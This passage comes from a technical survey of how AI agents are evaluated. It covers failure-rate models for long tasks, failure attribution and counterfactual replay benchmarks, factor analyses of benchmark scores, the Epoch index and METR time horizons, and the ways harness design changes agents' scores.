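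Ord based the model on data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task an agent completes half the time. The model predicts that the task length for 80% success is ln(0.8) / ln(0.5), or 0.32, times the length for 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% success on 15-minute tasks and 50% on 59-minute tasks, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's own paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that AI models' 80% lengths were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% lengths, compared with about a third in Ord's model.

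Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of a series of parts, where failing any one fails the task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. The fit doesn't show that agents recover badly, because repairs made soon after an error slow the decline in success without changing its shape. In the formula above, model B repairs three quarters of its errors, and its success rate still halves every 69 steps.

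In February 2026, Ord withdrew the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it falls as the task goes on. For every model, k was below 1, typically about 0.6, and for people it was 0.37. If k is 0.6, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks completes 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% at a constant failure rate, and 84% of six-minute tasks, compared with 93%.

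Zhao objects that such a curve can't show what happens within a task. Suppose an agent never fails on half of a benchmark's tasks and fails at 2% of steps on the other half. The average failure rate is 1% per step. If that rate applied to every task, the agent would complete 60.5% of 50-step tasks and 0.7% of 500-step tasks, but it actually completes 68% and 50%. The failure rate per step therefore seems to drop as tasks get longer, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 article.

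Repeated attempts can help show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant within each task, the agent should succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task, even when some tasks are much easier than others. If two successes in a row are more common than that, the failure rate must be rising. Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's data. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the older of two data sets.

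But this method assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment contradicts that assumption. If longer tasks have harder openings, the failure rate will seem to rise even if it doesn't. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work. Ord's original model remains a good rule of thumb for tasks near the 50% length, and *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, similarly treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law.

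Zhao recommends recording whether an agent is still on course at fixed points in a task, which requires examining the attempt as well as its result.

### Credit for progress

The AgentBoard benchmark (Ma et al., 2024) popularised partial credit for agents. It divides a task into subgoals and reports the largest share of them that the agent reached. This was useful when most models failed most long tasks, because a model that always got halfway and one that never got started both had a pass rate of zero.

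However, partial credit can't distinguish model A from model B. Both have a 1% chance of going permanently wrong at each step, so on average they get equally far. They differ in how many errors they make and repair. A successful 50-step attempt contains about 0.5 repaired errors on average for model A and about 1.5 for model B. To tell the models apart, an evaluator has to find the individual errors, including those in attempts that passed.

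Like a rubric score, a progress score can be high even when the result is useless. APIFlow-Bench grades the state of the simulated service separately from the agent's answer. Not counting the groups of chains that Wan and colleagues had set aside, 219 attempts at the 20-job chains failed. In 169 of these, every check of the service's state passed and only the answer was wrong, incomplete or missing.

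Of the 169 failures, 167 came from two of the simulated services, so the problem may lie in what those tasks ask for rather than in a general weakness in how agents report their results.

### Lists of failure types

A progress score shows how far an agent got but not why it stopped, so researchers read failed trajectories and sort the failures into types. The best-known list, MAST (Cemri and colleagues, 2025), has 14 types of failure for systems of several agents working together. These types came from a close reading of 150 trajectories, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that MAST now covers more than 1,600. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) groups MAST with TRAIL, which also combines a list of failure types with annotated trajectories.

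Such lists are useful only if different readers apply them the same way. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this for their own list, which covers behaviour in general and has 10 broad types of action and 46 narrower ones. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kappa between two of the researchers was 0.87 for the broad types and 0.72 for the narrower ones. Kappa between a language model and the main human coder was 0.74 and 0.71, respectively.

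These figures are good, but they come from only 20 sentences from research papers that describe what agents do. Agreement could well be lower on raw trajectories, which are longer and messier and in which nobody has summarised the relevant behaviour in advance.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a labelled error caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) points out that reading a finished trajectory can't separate a cause from something that merely occurred alongside it. For example, MAST reports that agents often failed to verify their work in successful attempts too. If an agent skips its checks in most of its successful attempts, a skipped check in a failed attempt does little to explain the failure.

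### One failure and three explanations

In the small online shop example, suppose a user asks an agent to raise the price of every product from the supplier Nordlys by 5%. There are 62 products, and 12 of them are seasonal and not currently for sale.

| Step | What the model wrote | What came back | Possible criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A plan (find the Nordlys products on sale, raise their prices, finish) and a search for the supplier | The supplier's record | Poor plan: the user asked for every product |
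| 2 | `list_products(supplier="Nordlys", status="active")` | A list of 50 products | Wrong call: the filter leaves out the seasonal products |
| 3 | A call that raises the 50 prices | "50 of 62 Nordlys products updated" | None |
| 4 | A closing message that all the prices have gone up | The attempt ends | Missed check: the last result shows that 12 are missing |

The grader finds 12 old prices and fails the attempt. A reviewer could trace the failure to the plan, which limited the job to products on sale, or blame the call as the first wrong action. Blaming the missed check is just as reasonable, because the agent had seen the number 62 and could still have updated the remaining products.

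Correcting just the plan, the call or the missed check could have saved the attempt. The choice of which to blame also affects what a developer does next. The plan and the call are errors, so blaming either suggests that p in the formula is too low. The missed check is a failure to repair an error, so blaming it suggests that r is too low.

### Naming the decisive step

In the Who&When benchmark (Zhang et al., 2025), a model reads a failed trajectory and must name the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. In the Nordlys example, that is probably step 1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the best results in the original Who&When paper were 25.5% on one part of the benchmark and 8.8% on the other. *AgenTracer*, which presents a small model trained for this task,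 reports that reasoning models' accuracy is generally below 10%.

Accuracy at finding the decisive step is still low in newer results on longer trajectories. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failures in which people had marked the decisive step. Half of the marked steps came at least 48 steps before the end. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best of five existing methods identified the exact step in 13.2% of cases. A new method, which organises the attempt's records before the model reads them, raised this to 24.1%.

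High scores can also be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif studied failures on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and found that a rule that always names the last step as the decisive one, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. They defined the decisive step strictly, as the first change to the records after which the agent can no longer reach the goal. When they replayed the attempts, they found such a step in only 66 of 596 failures. In the other 530, the agent had stopped too early. These failures still needed a label, so the convention was to mark the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end.

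The Nordlys failure belongs to this larger group, because the agent could still have raised the last 12 prices after step 3. When an agent doesn't hand the task over to a person, the convention marks its last use of a tool, which here is step 3, the only step nobody would criticise. On the 66 failures with a confirmed decisive step, naming the last step did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend reporting how much a method outperforms such simple rules.

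Another way to get reliable labels is to create the failures deliberately. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful attempt exactly, inserts one error and lets the attempt continue. This produced 12,326 failures, each with a known cause. The method avoids disagreements between annotators, but it leaves out cases like the Nordlys one, in which several flaws combine.

### Replaying an attempt with one step changed

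The most direct way to test an explanation is to correct the suspected step and see whether the agent succeeds. In the Nordlys example, an evaluator would restore the shop's records to their state before step 2, remove the filter from the call, and let the same agent continue. One success proves little, since the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway, so the evaluator needs to compare several continuations with the corrected call to several with the original one.

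*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is a benchmark built around this idea. It uses 62 failures from a simulated back office, where agents handle refunds, recalls and stock. The failed attempts averaged 66 steps. Thirteen models read each one and proposed one replacement action at a single step. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action at the same step. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

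In one failure, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. The models' proposals led to very different results:

| Proposed correction | Models that chose it | Successes after the correction | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a better email at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
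| Look up a different order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Change the amount of a refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The last proposal made things worse, and the second set of continuations was needed to measure by how much. Across all 62 failures, the best model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51.3 points. None of the differences between the 13 models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the study doesn't establish a ranking.

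The results show that agreeing with other models on a step and repairing a failure are different skills. GPT-6 Astra chose the step most popular among the other models on 87% of the failures, more than any other model, but ranked eighth in repair success. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol always choose the last step, a shortcut that works well on some labelled data, its score fell by 17.1 points.

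A successful repair doesn't identify the root cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could lead to success, and either repair would earn full credit. That is the right standard for rescuing the attempt, but it doesn't show whether the agent plans badly or checks badly.

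*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead divides the credit between steps. It uses Shapley values, which measure how much each correction adds, averaged over every possible order of making the corrections. If each of the three corrections in the Nordlys example guaranteed success on its own, each would get a third of the credit. In a test on an artificial model in which two steps jointly determined the result, the method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third step almost nothing. Shah validated the method only on artificial models of this kind, so how well it works on real agents is still unknown.

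#### What replay costs

Testing a proposed correction in ReplayRCA takes up to ten continuations. Testing one correction at every step of an average failure would take 660 continuations, and most steps have more than one possible correction. Canale and Soulis used small models as the agents because a leading model would have needed 10 to 100 times as much computing power per correction.

Usable failures also become rare as agents improve. The benchmark uses only failures that recur, because a one-off failure often disappears on replay whatever correction is applied. On one set of 20 tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 usable failures. The stronger Qwen 3.8 Flash made 210 first attempts at 70 tasks, including those 20, and produced no usable failures.

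Finally, the evaluator has to restore the earlier situation exactly, which is impossible if the agent has sent a real email or moved real money. Even in a simulation, a restored copy can be subtly wrong. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and compared how the original and a restored copy continued from each point. A fixed script chose the actions, so any difference had to come from the restoration. The copies looked identical to the saved states, but when tools failed at random 20% of the time, 20 of the 24 continuations differed from the original.

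The saved states had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which tool calls would fail. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that too, all the continuations matched. None of the differences had changed the final grade, because the script retried failed calls. A model might have reacted differently, and the evaluator could then have mistaken the effect of a faulty copy for the effect of the correction. Canale and Soulis guard against this by repeating every recorded action and checking that each result is identical before they change anything.

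## Whether benchmark scores show one ability or several

A model that beats another at repairing software usually also beats it at customer service, science questions and following instructions. If nearly all scores rise and fall together, one number might describe a model almost as well as separate scores for planning, tool use and error recovery, which many tests treat as separate skills.

### From correlations to factors

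The correlation between two tests measures how closely their scores move together across models. It is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when there is no such relation, and negative when high scores on one test go with low scores on the other. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Year | Software repair | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20% | 30% |
| B | 2024 | 30% | 20% |
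| C | 2026 | 70% | 80% |
| D | 2026 | 80% | 70% |

Across all four, the correlation is 0.92. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. In this table that sum is simply the average of the two tests, and it captures 96% of the variation. The other 4% is the difference between the two tests. (With two tests and a correlation of r, the shares are (1 + r)/2 and (1 − r)/2.)

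The first component, which accounts for 96% of the variation, doesn't help someone choose between C and D, because both models average 75%. The remaining 4% reflects the difference between them, which is that C is better at customer service and D at repair. The first component is so large because most of the variation in the table is progress between 2024 and 2026, and within each year the correlation is −1.

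Factor analysis, a closely related method, treats each score as the sum of a few hidden factors shared by several tests and a part specific to that test. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly its scores depend on that factor. The analyst has to decide how many factors to keep, and that decision can affect whether the scores appear to show one ability or several.

### One dominant factor

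In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied these methods to the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that runs every model through the same harness. Zhu used data from 6 July 2026 and dropped the models and benchmarks with too few scores, which left 421 configurations and twelve benchmarks. One model can have several configurations with different reasoning settings.

Zhu calls four of the twelve benchmarks economic because their tasks resemble paid work. These are GDPval, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ²-bench and the banking tasks of τ³-bench. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific programming, hard terminal tasks, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all twelve, and the main results are based on them.

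Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. To decide how many factors to keep, Zhu used parallel analysis, which compares the real components with those from a table of random numbers of the same size. Each benchmark contributes one unit of variance, for a total of twelve. The first component captured 9.53 units (79.4%), far above the 1.79 that random data exceed only 5% of the time. The second captured 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the method kept only one factor.

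As in the invented table, much of this is progress over time. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the models' scores on the leading factor. Zhu then removed the part of each benchmark score that release date predicted and repeated the analysis. In a three-factor version, the first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain (interval −5.3 to 32.7) and is just below the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance for a substantial effect.

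A large first factor remained after this adjustment, so release date probably does not fully explain it. Models released in the same month differ in size and in how long they reason, and either difference could affect many scores at once.

None of this proves that the twelve benchmarks measure one ability. Zhu points out that several abilities improving together would produce the same pattern. Shoe size and vocabulary, for example, are strongly correlated across children of all ages because both increase with age.

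### What one number leaves out

Zhu also tested whether one number was enough to predict a benchmark's scores. For each economic benchmark, Zhu used a statistical method to predict scores from the other eleven benchmarks, then checked the predictions on configurations that had not been used to fit the method. The plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation, compared with 80.8% for three factors.

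That gain is small but unlikely to be chance, at least with the linear methods, which add up weighted scores. On a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1, the squared error fell by 0.037, with an interval from 0.019 to 0.055. With two methods based on decision trees, using the factors instead of the average raised the squared error by 0.23 and 0.18. The linear result deserves more weight because the tree methods predicted worse than the best linear method even from the plain average. But since the direction of the effect depends on the method, these results only weakly support any particular set of abilities.

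Several factors also predicted seven of the other eight benchmarks better than one average did, so the gain wasn't specific to economic benchmarks. The whole set seems to have more than one dimension, but Zhu's results don't establish that paid work is a separate ability. Zhu did not run the stricter test of hiding all four economic benchmarks at once.

With three factors and the date adjustment, the benchmarks fall into fairly sensible groups. GDPval and both Terminal-Bench sets depend mostly on the first factor, graduate-level science questions and instruction following on the second, and very hard physics problems on the third. But the factors are strongly correlated with each other, and parallel analysis doesn't support separating them.

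The analysis found no factor for planning, tool use or error recovery, and it was very unlikely to find one. Factor analysis can separate two skills only if some tests depend more on one and some more on the other. Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench each require all three skills but report a single pass rate, which combines them. To test whether recovery is a separate ability, a researcher would need to run several recovery tests and several planning tests on the same large group of models.

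#### Why other studies count three or eight

Zhu reviews earlier studies that found very different numbers of factors. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found one strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

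More varied tests can reveal more factors, so these results needn't conflict. The number of factors also depends on the rule used to count them. On Zhu's 96 configurations, parallel analysis gave one factor, while another common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, gave four. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if it is larger than chance would produce, whereas the Bayesian information criterion adds one only if it improves the fit enough to justify a more complicated model. Parallel analysis could therefore easily miss a small but real second ability that the other rule detects.

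### Predicting agents from cheaper tests

If one ability lies behind most scores, short, cheap questions should predict how well a model does as an agent. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PACE* with 14 models and four agentic benchmarks: GAIA, SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with images, and SWT-Bench, in which agents write tests that expose bugs. All the agents used the same harness. The questions, about 60,000 in total, came from 19 benchmarks that involve no agent, including BFCL and PlanBench.

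For each agentic benchmark, a program chose the 100 questions whose results best predicted the models' scores on that benchmark. To test the predictions, Song and colleagues left out each of the 14 models in turn, chose the questions and fitted the prediction formula using the other 13, and predicted the score of the model left out. The average error was 3.8 points, and the rank correlation between predicted and real scores averaged 0.81. Running the questions cost less than 1% as much as running the full agentic tests.

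On SWE-bench Verified, the average error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was the lowest, at 0.67. This is probably because the 14 models had similar scores, so even small prediction errors often put two models in the wrong order.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair code from a written bug report, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict its scores involved images, such as visual puzzles. Only seven tested writing code and eleven tested planning. According to Song and colleagues, most of these models could already answer the coding questions, so those questions didn't separate strong models from weak ones, whereas the visual puzzles did. A question can therefore predict success at a task without testing any skill the task needs. It may do so simply because developers who make better coding models also tend to make models that are better at puzzles.

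An earlier study, *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025), appears to contradict this one. It compared the scores of up to twelve models on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming with their scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-bench. Most of the correlations were weak, and many were negative. Six models that scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified.

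This is much weaker evidence against a general ability than it looks. When nearly all models have almost the same MMLU score, the remaining differences are mostly noise and can't predict much. In the invented table, leaving out the 2024 models changes the correlation from 0.92 to −1. The comparison also took each model's general score from the base version, before the training that teaches it to follow instructions and use tools, but took its agentic score from the finished version. Two similar base models can become very different agents if their developers train them differently afterwards.

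Qin and colleagues also found signs of a shared ability within agentic work. A few models, such as GLM-4.5, did well on nearly all the agentic benchmarks. The researchers also turned real agents' trajectories into short questions, such as choosing the best next step, and found that base models' answers correlated strongly with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified. The two studies are compatible because well-chosen questions can predict a lot even when the total score on an easy test predicts little.

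### Two scales built on one dimension

Two widely used measures of AI progress score every model on a single scale. This makes it convenient to compare models that never took the same tests, or tests that are too easy for one generation of models and too hard for another. Both measures assume that one number is enough to describe a model's ability.

#### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from the research group Epoch AI and follows a method that Ho and colleagues described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is

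score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer searches for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and slope (a) that together best reproduce all the known scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough overlaps connect them. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 169 should score about 71% on it, and one with a capability of 174 about 80%.

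Those two capabilities are real values of the index. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Later that month, Epoch found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with the new record. The units have no meaning of their own, so a model that scores 174 is not "3% more capable" than one that scores 169.

The formula has no term for being good at one kind of benchmark and bad at another, so it predicts the same score on every benchmark for two models with the same index. If Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have different strengths, those differences count as errors around the curve. This is a reasonable simplification for following progress over several years, but it leaves out what someone needs to know to choose between the two models for a particular job.

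#### The time horizon

METR's time horizon uses human working time as the scale of difficulty. Its researchers time skilled people on each task, or estimate how long the task would take them, and have the agents attempt the same tasks. For each agent they fit a falling curve:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b controls how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon.

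In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks are software tasks, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do half of all the tasks that take a person 27 hours.

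The curve is based on the assumption that tasks which take people equally long are, on average, about equally hard for an agent. This assumption fails badly across different kinds of work. In July 2025, METR compared horizons on several existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* and found differences of more than a hundredfold. Leading models had horizons of around an hour or more on many reasoning and programming benchmarks, but only about two minutes when they had to operate a computer through its screen. Screen-based agents have improved a great deal since then, but the results still show that a single horizon can hide very large differences between skills.

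The order of models can also change with task length. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B scored almost the same on short tasks (75.8% and 74.7%), but Llama was 20 points ahead on very long ones. GLM-4.5 Air ranked first on short tasks with 94.9% and fourth on very long ones with 66.7%. Differences in how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, which is b in METR's formula, could produce these changes in rank, and a model's time horizon alone doesn't show that steepness. *The Horizon Gap* likewise treats the growth of time horizons as a trend across generations of models, which doesn't establish how any one model's reliability changes with task length.

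### How models rise together and fail on different tasks

Results on single tasks show something very different from benchmark averages. In August 2026, Srinivasan divided the variance in the outcomes of individual attempts among its sources. Overall differences between agents explained less than 3% of it, while the pairing of agent and task explained between 7% and 23%. A pairing effect means that an agent does better or worse on a particular task than its general strength and the task's difficulty would predict. For example, a generally weaker agent might reliably solve a database problem that a stronger one fails to solve.

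The agent can account for little of the variance in single outcomes even when one component captures 79.4% of the variance in benchmark scores, mostly because benchmark scores are averages. Suppose the agent accounts for 3% of the variance in single outcomes, the pairing of agent and task for 15%, and chance for 32%. The remaining 50% comes from some tasks being harder for every agent, which doesn't affect comparisons between agents on the same tasks.

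For a single task, the agent's general strength is then 3 parts out of 50 (3 + 15 + 32). Two tasks would have a correlation of only 0.06 across agents, so they would seem to have almost nothing in common. Averaging over a benchmark of 100 tasks shrinks the pairing effects and chance from a combined 47 parts to 0.47. General strength is now 3 parts out of 3.47, and two such benchmarks would have a correlation of 0.86, so the same agents with the same skills would seem to differ almost entirely in one ability.

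This calculation assumes that pairing effects are unrelated across tasks. If an agent is good at database tasks in general, its advantage won't cancel out on a benchmark full of them. Advantages like this could form a second or third factor, and sub-skill tests are meant to detect them. The size of the pairing effect alone doesn't show how much of it follows such a pattern and how much is specific to each task.

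Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found evidence that some differences between models are specific to one benchmark. They analysed almost 30,000 attempts on nine agentic benchmarks and separated these differences from those that persist across benchmarks. Their reliability measure is the share of the variation in measured model scores that reflects the persistent differences. They projected that a ranking of models would have a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark, and 0.75 if the same number of tasks were spread over all nine.

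The gain from spreading the tasks across benchmarks implies that models have strengths specific to particular benchmarks, because spreading them would make no difference if every benchmark measured only the same general ability. Some of these strengths may come from the pairing of a model with a harness rather than from the model alone.

Hardy and colleagues also found a shared component. Their estimate of it matched the order of models on four benchmarks outside the analysis better than the plain average score did, with an average agreement of 0.79 compared with 0.46 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The comparisons included only 6 to 20 models each, and they don't regard them as proof of a single agentic ability.

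The best agent for a task can also depend on the environment. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compared agents on the same eight tasks in a full simulated company and in a much smaller environment built for each task. In three of the eight tasks, the best agent in one environment was not the best in the other. Each comparison rests on only 20 to 56 checks per agent and condition, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. An evaluator could find out by repeating the tasks and seeing which reversals persist.

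Sub-skill scores need a similar check. Better models tend to score higher on planning, tool use and recovery alike, so recovery scores should correlate strongly with pass rates across models from several years, even if recovery made little difference. Comparing models with about the same overall pass rate is more informative. If those with better recovery scores do better on new tasks where tools often fail, but no better where tools always work, the recovery score is measuring something that the overall pass rate leaves out.

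## What a harness does and how each part can change a score

In the checkout example, the agent could have failed if the harness had shown it a different 100 lines of search results or rejected a tool call because of a stray comma. Guo and colleagues divide the work of a harness into six responsibilities: observation, context, control, action, state, and verification and governance. The table below instead lists the parts in the order a single step uses them.

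| Part | What goes in | What comes out | How a pass can become a fail | Skill it supports or replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | The opening of every prompt | An instruction to be brief leads the model to skip a test | Planning, following rules |
| Tool definitions | Names, arguments and descriptions of tools | The actions open to the model | A tool the model is used to is missing | Choosing tools |
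| Context management | The whole history | The part that fits in the context window | A detail the model needs is gone | Keeping track of earlier results |
| Parser | The model's text | A command, or an error | A call with a small mistake never runs | Writing exact calls |
| Error handling | A failed command | A message, a warning or an automatic retry | The message leaves out the cause | Recovering from errors |
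| Limits | Output, steps and time used so far | Shortened output, or the end of the trial | The trial ends one step before the repair | Working economically |
| Self-check | An edit, or the finished work | A list of problems | A false alarm leads the model to undo a good repair | Checking its own work |
| Stopping rule | The model's latest message | Another step, or the end of the trial | A progress report without a tool call ends the trial | Judging that the job is done |

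Few studies change one of these parts while keeping the others fixed. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a small harness with interchangeable parts to do this in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*. They varied planning, tools and context management for four open models: Nemotron-3 with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5.

### The system prompt

The harness resends the system prompt at every step, so each added instruction uses tokens every time. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as a harness grows. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding harness, with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each.

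Between the first five releases and the last five, the opening prompt grew by about 8% and the number of model turns by 18%. Token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. The pass rate varied between 23% and 39%, with no significant trend.

That 16-point range overstates how much the releases differed. The two runs of a release disagreed on 12.3% of tasks, and that much randomness would produce a gap of roughly ten points between the best and worst of 35 identical releases. The pass rate rose from 27% to 34% after one release made a five-line change to the default sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its words. That rise could be partly chance, and the release also changed the format of the tool definitions, which may have contributed.

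A system prompt also describes less of a harness than it used to. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eight harnesses in April and July 2026 and found that rules for the agent's behaviour were moving from the prompt into configuration settings.

### Plans and tools

The planning parts of Fan and colleagues' harness are an instruction to write a plan, a tool for updating it, and a copy of the current plan in every later prompt. The table shows the pass rates with everything switched on, without the planning parts, and with a shell in place of the special tools for reading, searching and editing files.

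| Model | SWE-bench Verified: full | No plan | Shell only | Terminal-Bench 2.1: full | No plan | Shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 13.5% | 9.0% | 3.4% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 28.1% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 67.8% | 69.4% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 50.6% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 68.6% | 69.0% | 45.4% | 37.1% | 39.3% | 43.8% |

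Planning clearly helped only the smallest model, mostly by keeping it from stopping too early rather than by making it better at choosing steps. On SWE-bench Verified, 68.6% of that model's trials ended before it had edited a file when it had no plan, compared with 27.8% when it had one. For the two strongest models, planning cut costs on SWE-bench Verified by about 30%, largely because they did less checking after an edit. Their pass rates were slightly lower with planning, but those differences could be due to chance.

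The idea of designing tools especially for models goes back to SWE-agent, a 2024 harness. Guo and colleagues credit SWE-agent with the first experimental evidence that a better interface can substantially raise a model's SWE-bench score. Fan and colleagues tested the effect of removing such tools.

Without the special tools, Mistral lost 23 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 32.8% of its trials ended with no edit, compared with 1.2% with them. It gained almost seven points on Terminal-Bench, though that gain isn't statistically significant. It had already been using the shell for 72% of its actions there, so it relied less on the special tools. The largest Nemotron model gained on both benchmarks and cost less than half as much on SWE-bench Verified, apparently because it packed several operations into one command.

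This is an interaction between the model and a single part of the harness. Its exact cause is less certain, because the special tools also blocked edits to files the model hadn't read and checked Python files for mistakes after each edit. The shell-only version had neither safeguard.

### Context management

The context window has to hold several things at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes this as an inequality:

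C ≥ S + M + T + H + R

C is the size of the window, S the system prompt, M any stored memories or retrieved documents, T the tool definitions, H the history and R the space reserved for the model's output. If the window holds 32,000 tokens and the system prompt, tool definitions and reserved space take up 12,000, then 20,000 are left for the history. Two test reports of 8,000 tokens each would nearly fill that space.

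When the history no longer fits in the context window, a harness can end the trial, cut old tool results, replace them with a summary, or store them where the model can look them up. Fan and colleagues compared these options at different window sizes. Averaged over four models, managing the context added 35.7 points on SWE-bench Verified with a window of 32,000 tokens, 15.9 with 64,000, 5.5 with 96,000 and 2.7 with 128,000. In the smallest window, summarising old messages raised the largest Nemotron model's score from 6.4% to 58.4%.

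Most of the gain from context management came from preventing overflows that would have ended trials. Without it, 78.7% of trials overflowed the smallest context window and 8.7% overflowed the largest. Using any method affected the pass rate much more than the choice of method did. Being able to look up deleted results didn't help, and the models never used this ability in more than half of the settings that offered it.

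Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a similar pattern with a harness called Yuj. In the control version, the model saw the full conversation, and the trial ended when the window was full. The other version began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the newest four results whole and kept only the beginning and end of older ones, with less text the older they were. In one trial, a result of 26,684 characters shrank to 512. These are the numbers of tasks that Qwen3.6 solved, out of 169 from SWE-bench Verified:

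| Context window | Control | With shortening and other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

Context management may not account for all 29 extra tasks, because the second version also warned the model when it repeated itself or stopped making progress, and corrected some predictable mistakes in commands. The shortening probably accounts for most of the gain, since the advantage disappeared in the widest window. But the warnings could also help more in a small window, where every wasted step uses up scarce space, and Lewis didn't test the changes separately.

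Each version had only one trial per task, so run-to-run variation wasn't measured. In the smallest window, though, 34 tasks passed only with the changes and five passed only without them, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The changed version also took about twice as many model turns, because the control often stopped early. The result therefore shows that being able to continue helps, but doesn't show that the agent used its steps more efficiently.

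A window of 20,480 tokens is very small for a current model, but long tasks can fill large windows too. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) gave agents office tasks with about 128,000 tokens of relevant material and tested different aids added to a simple loop. When the harness reported the remaining space after each tool call, Gemini-3-Flash's score rose from 21.3% to 33.3%, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking's fell from 10.7% to 4.0%. All four models tested did better when they could write a short program that called the tools and returned only the final result.

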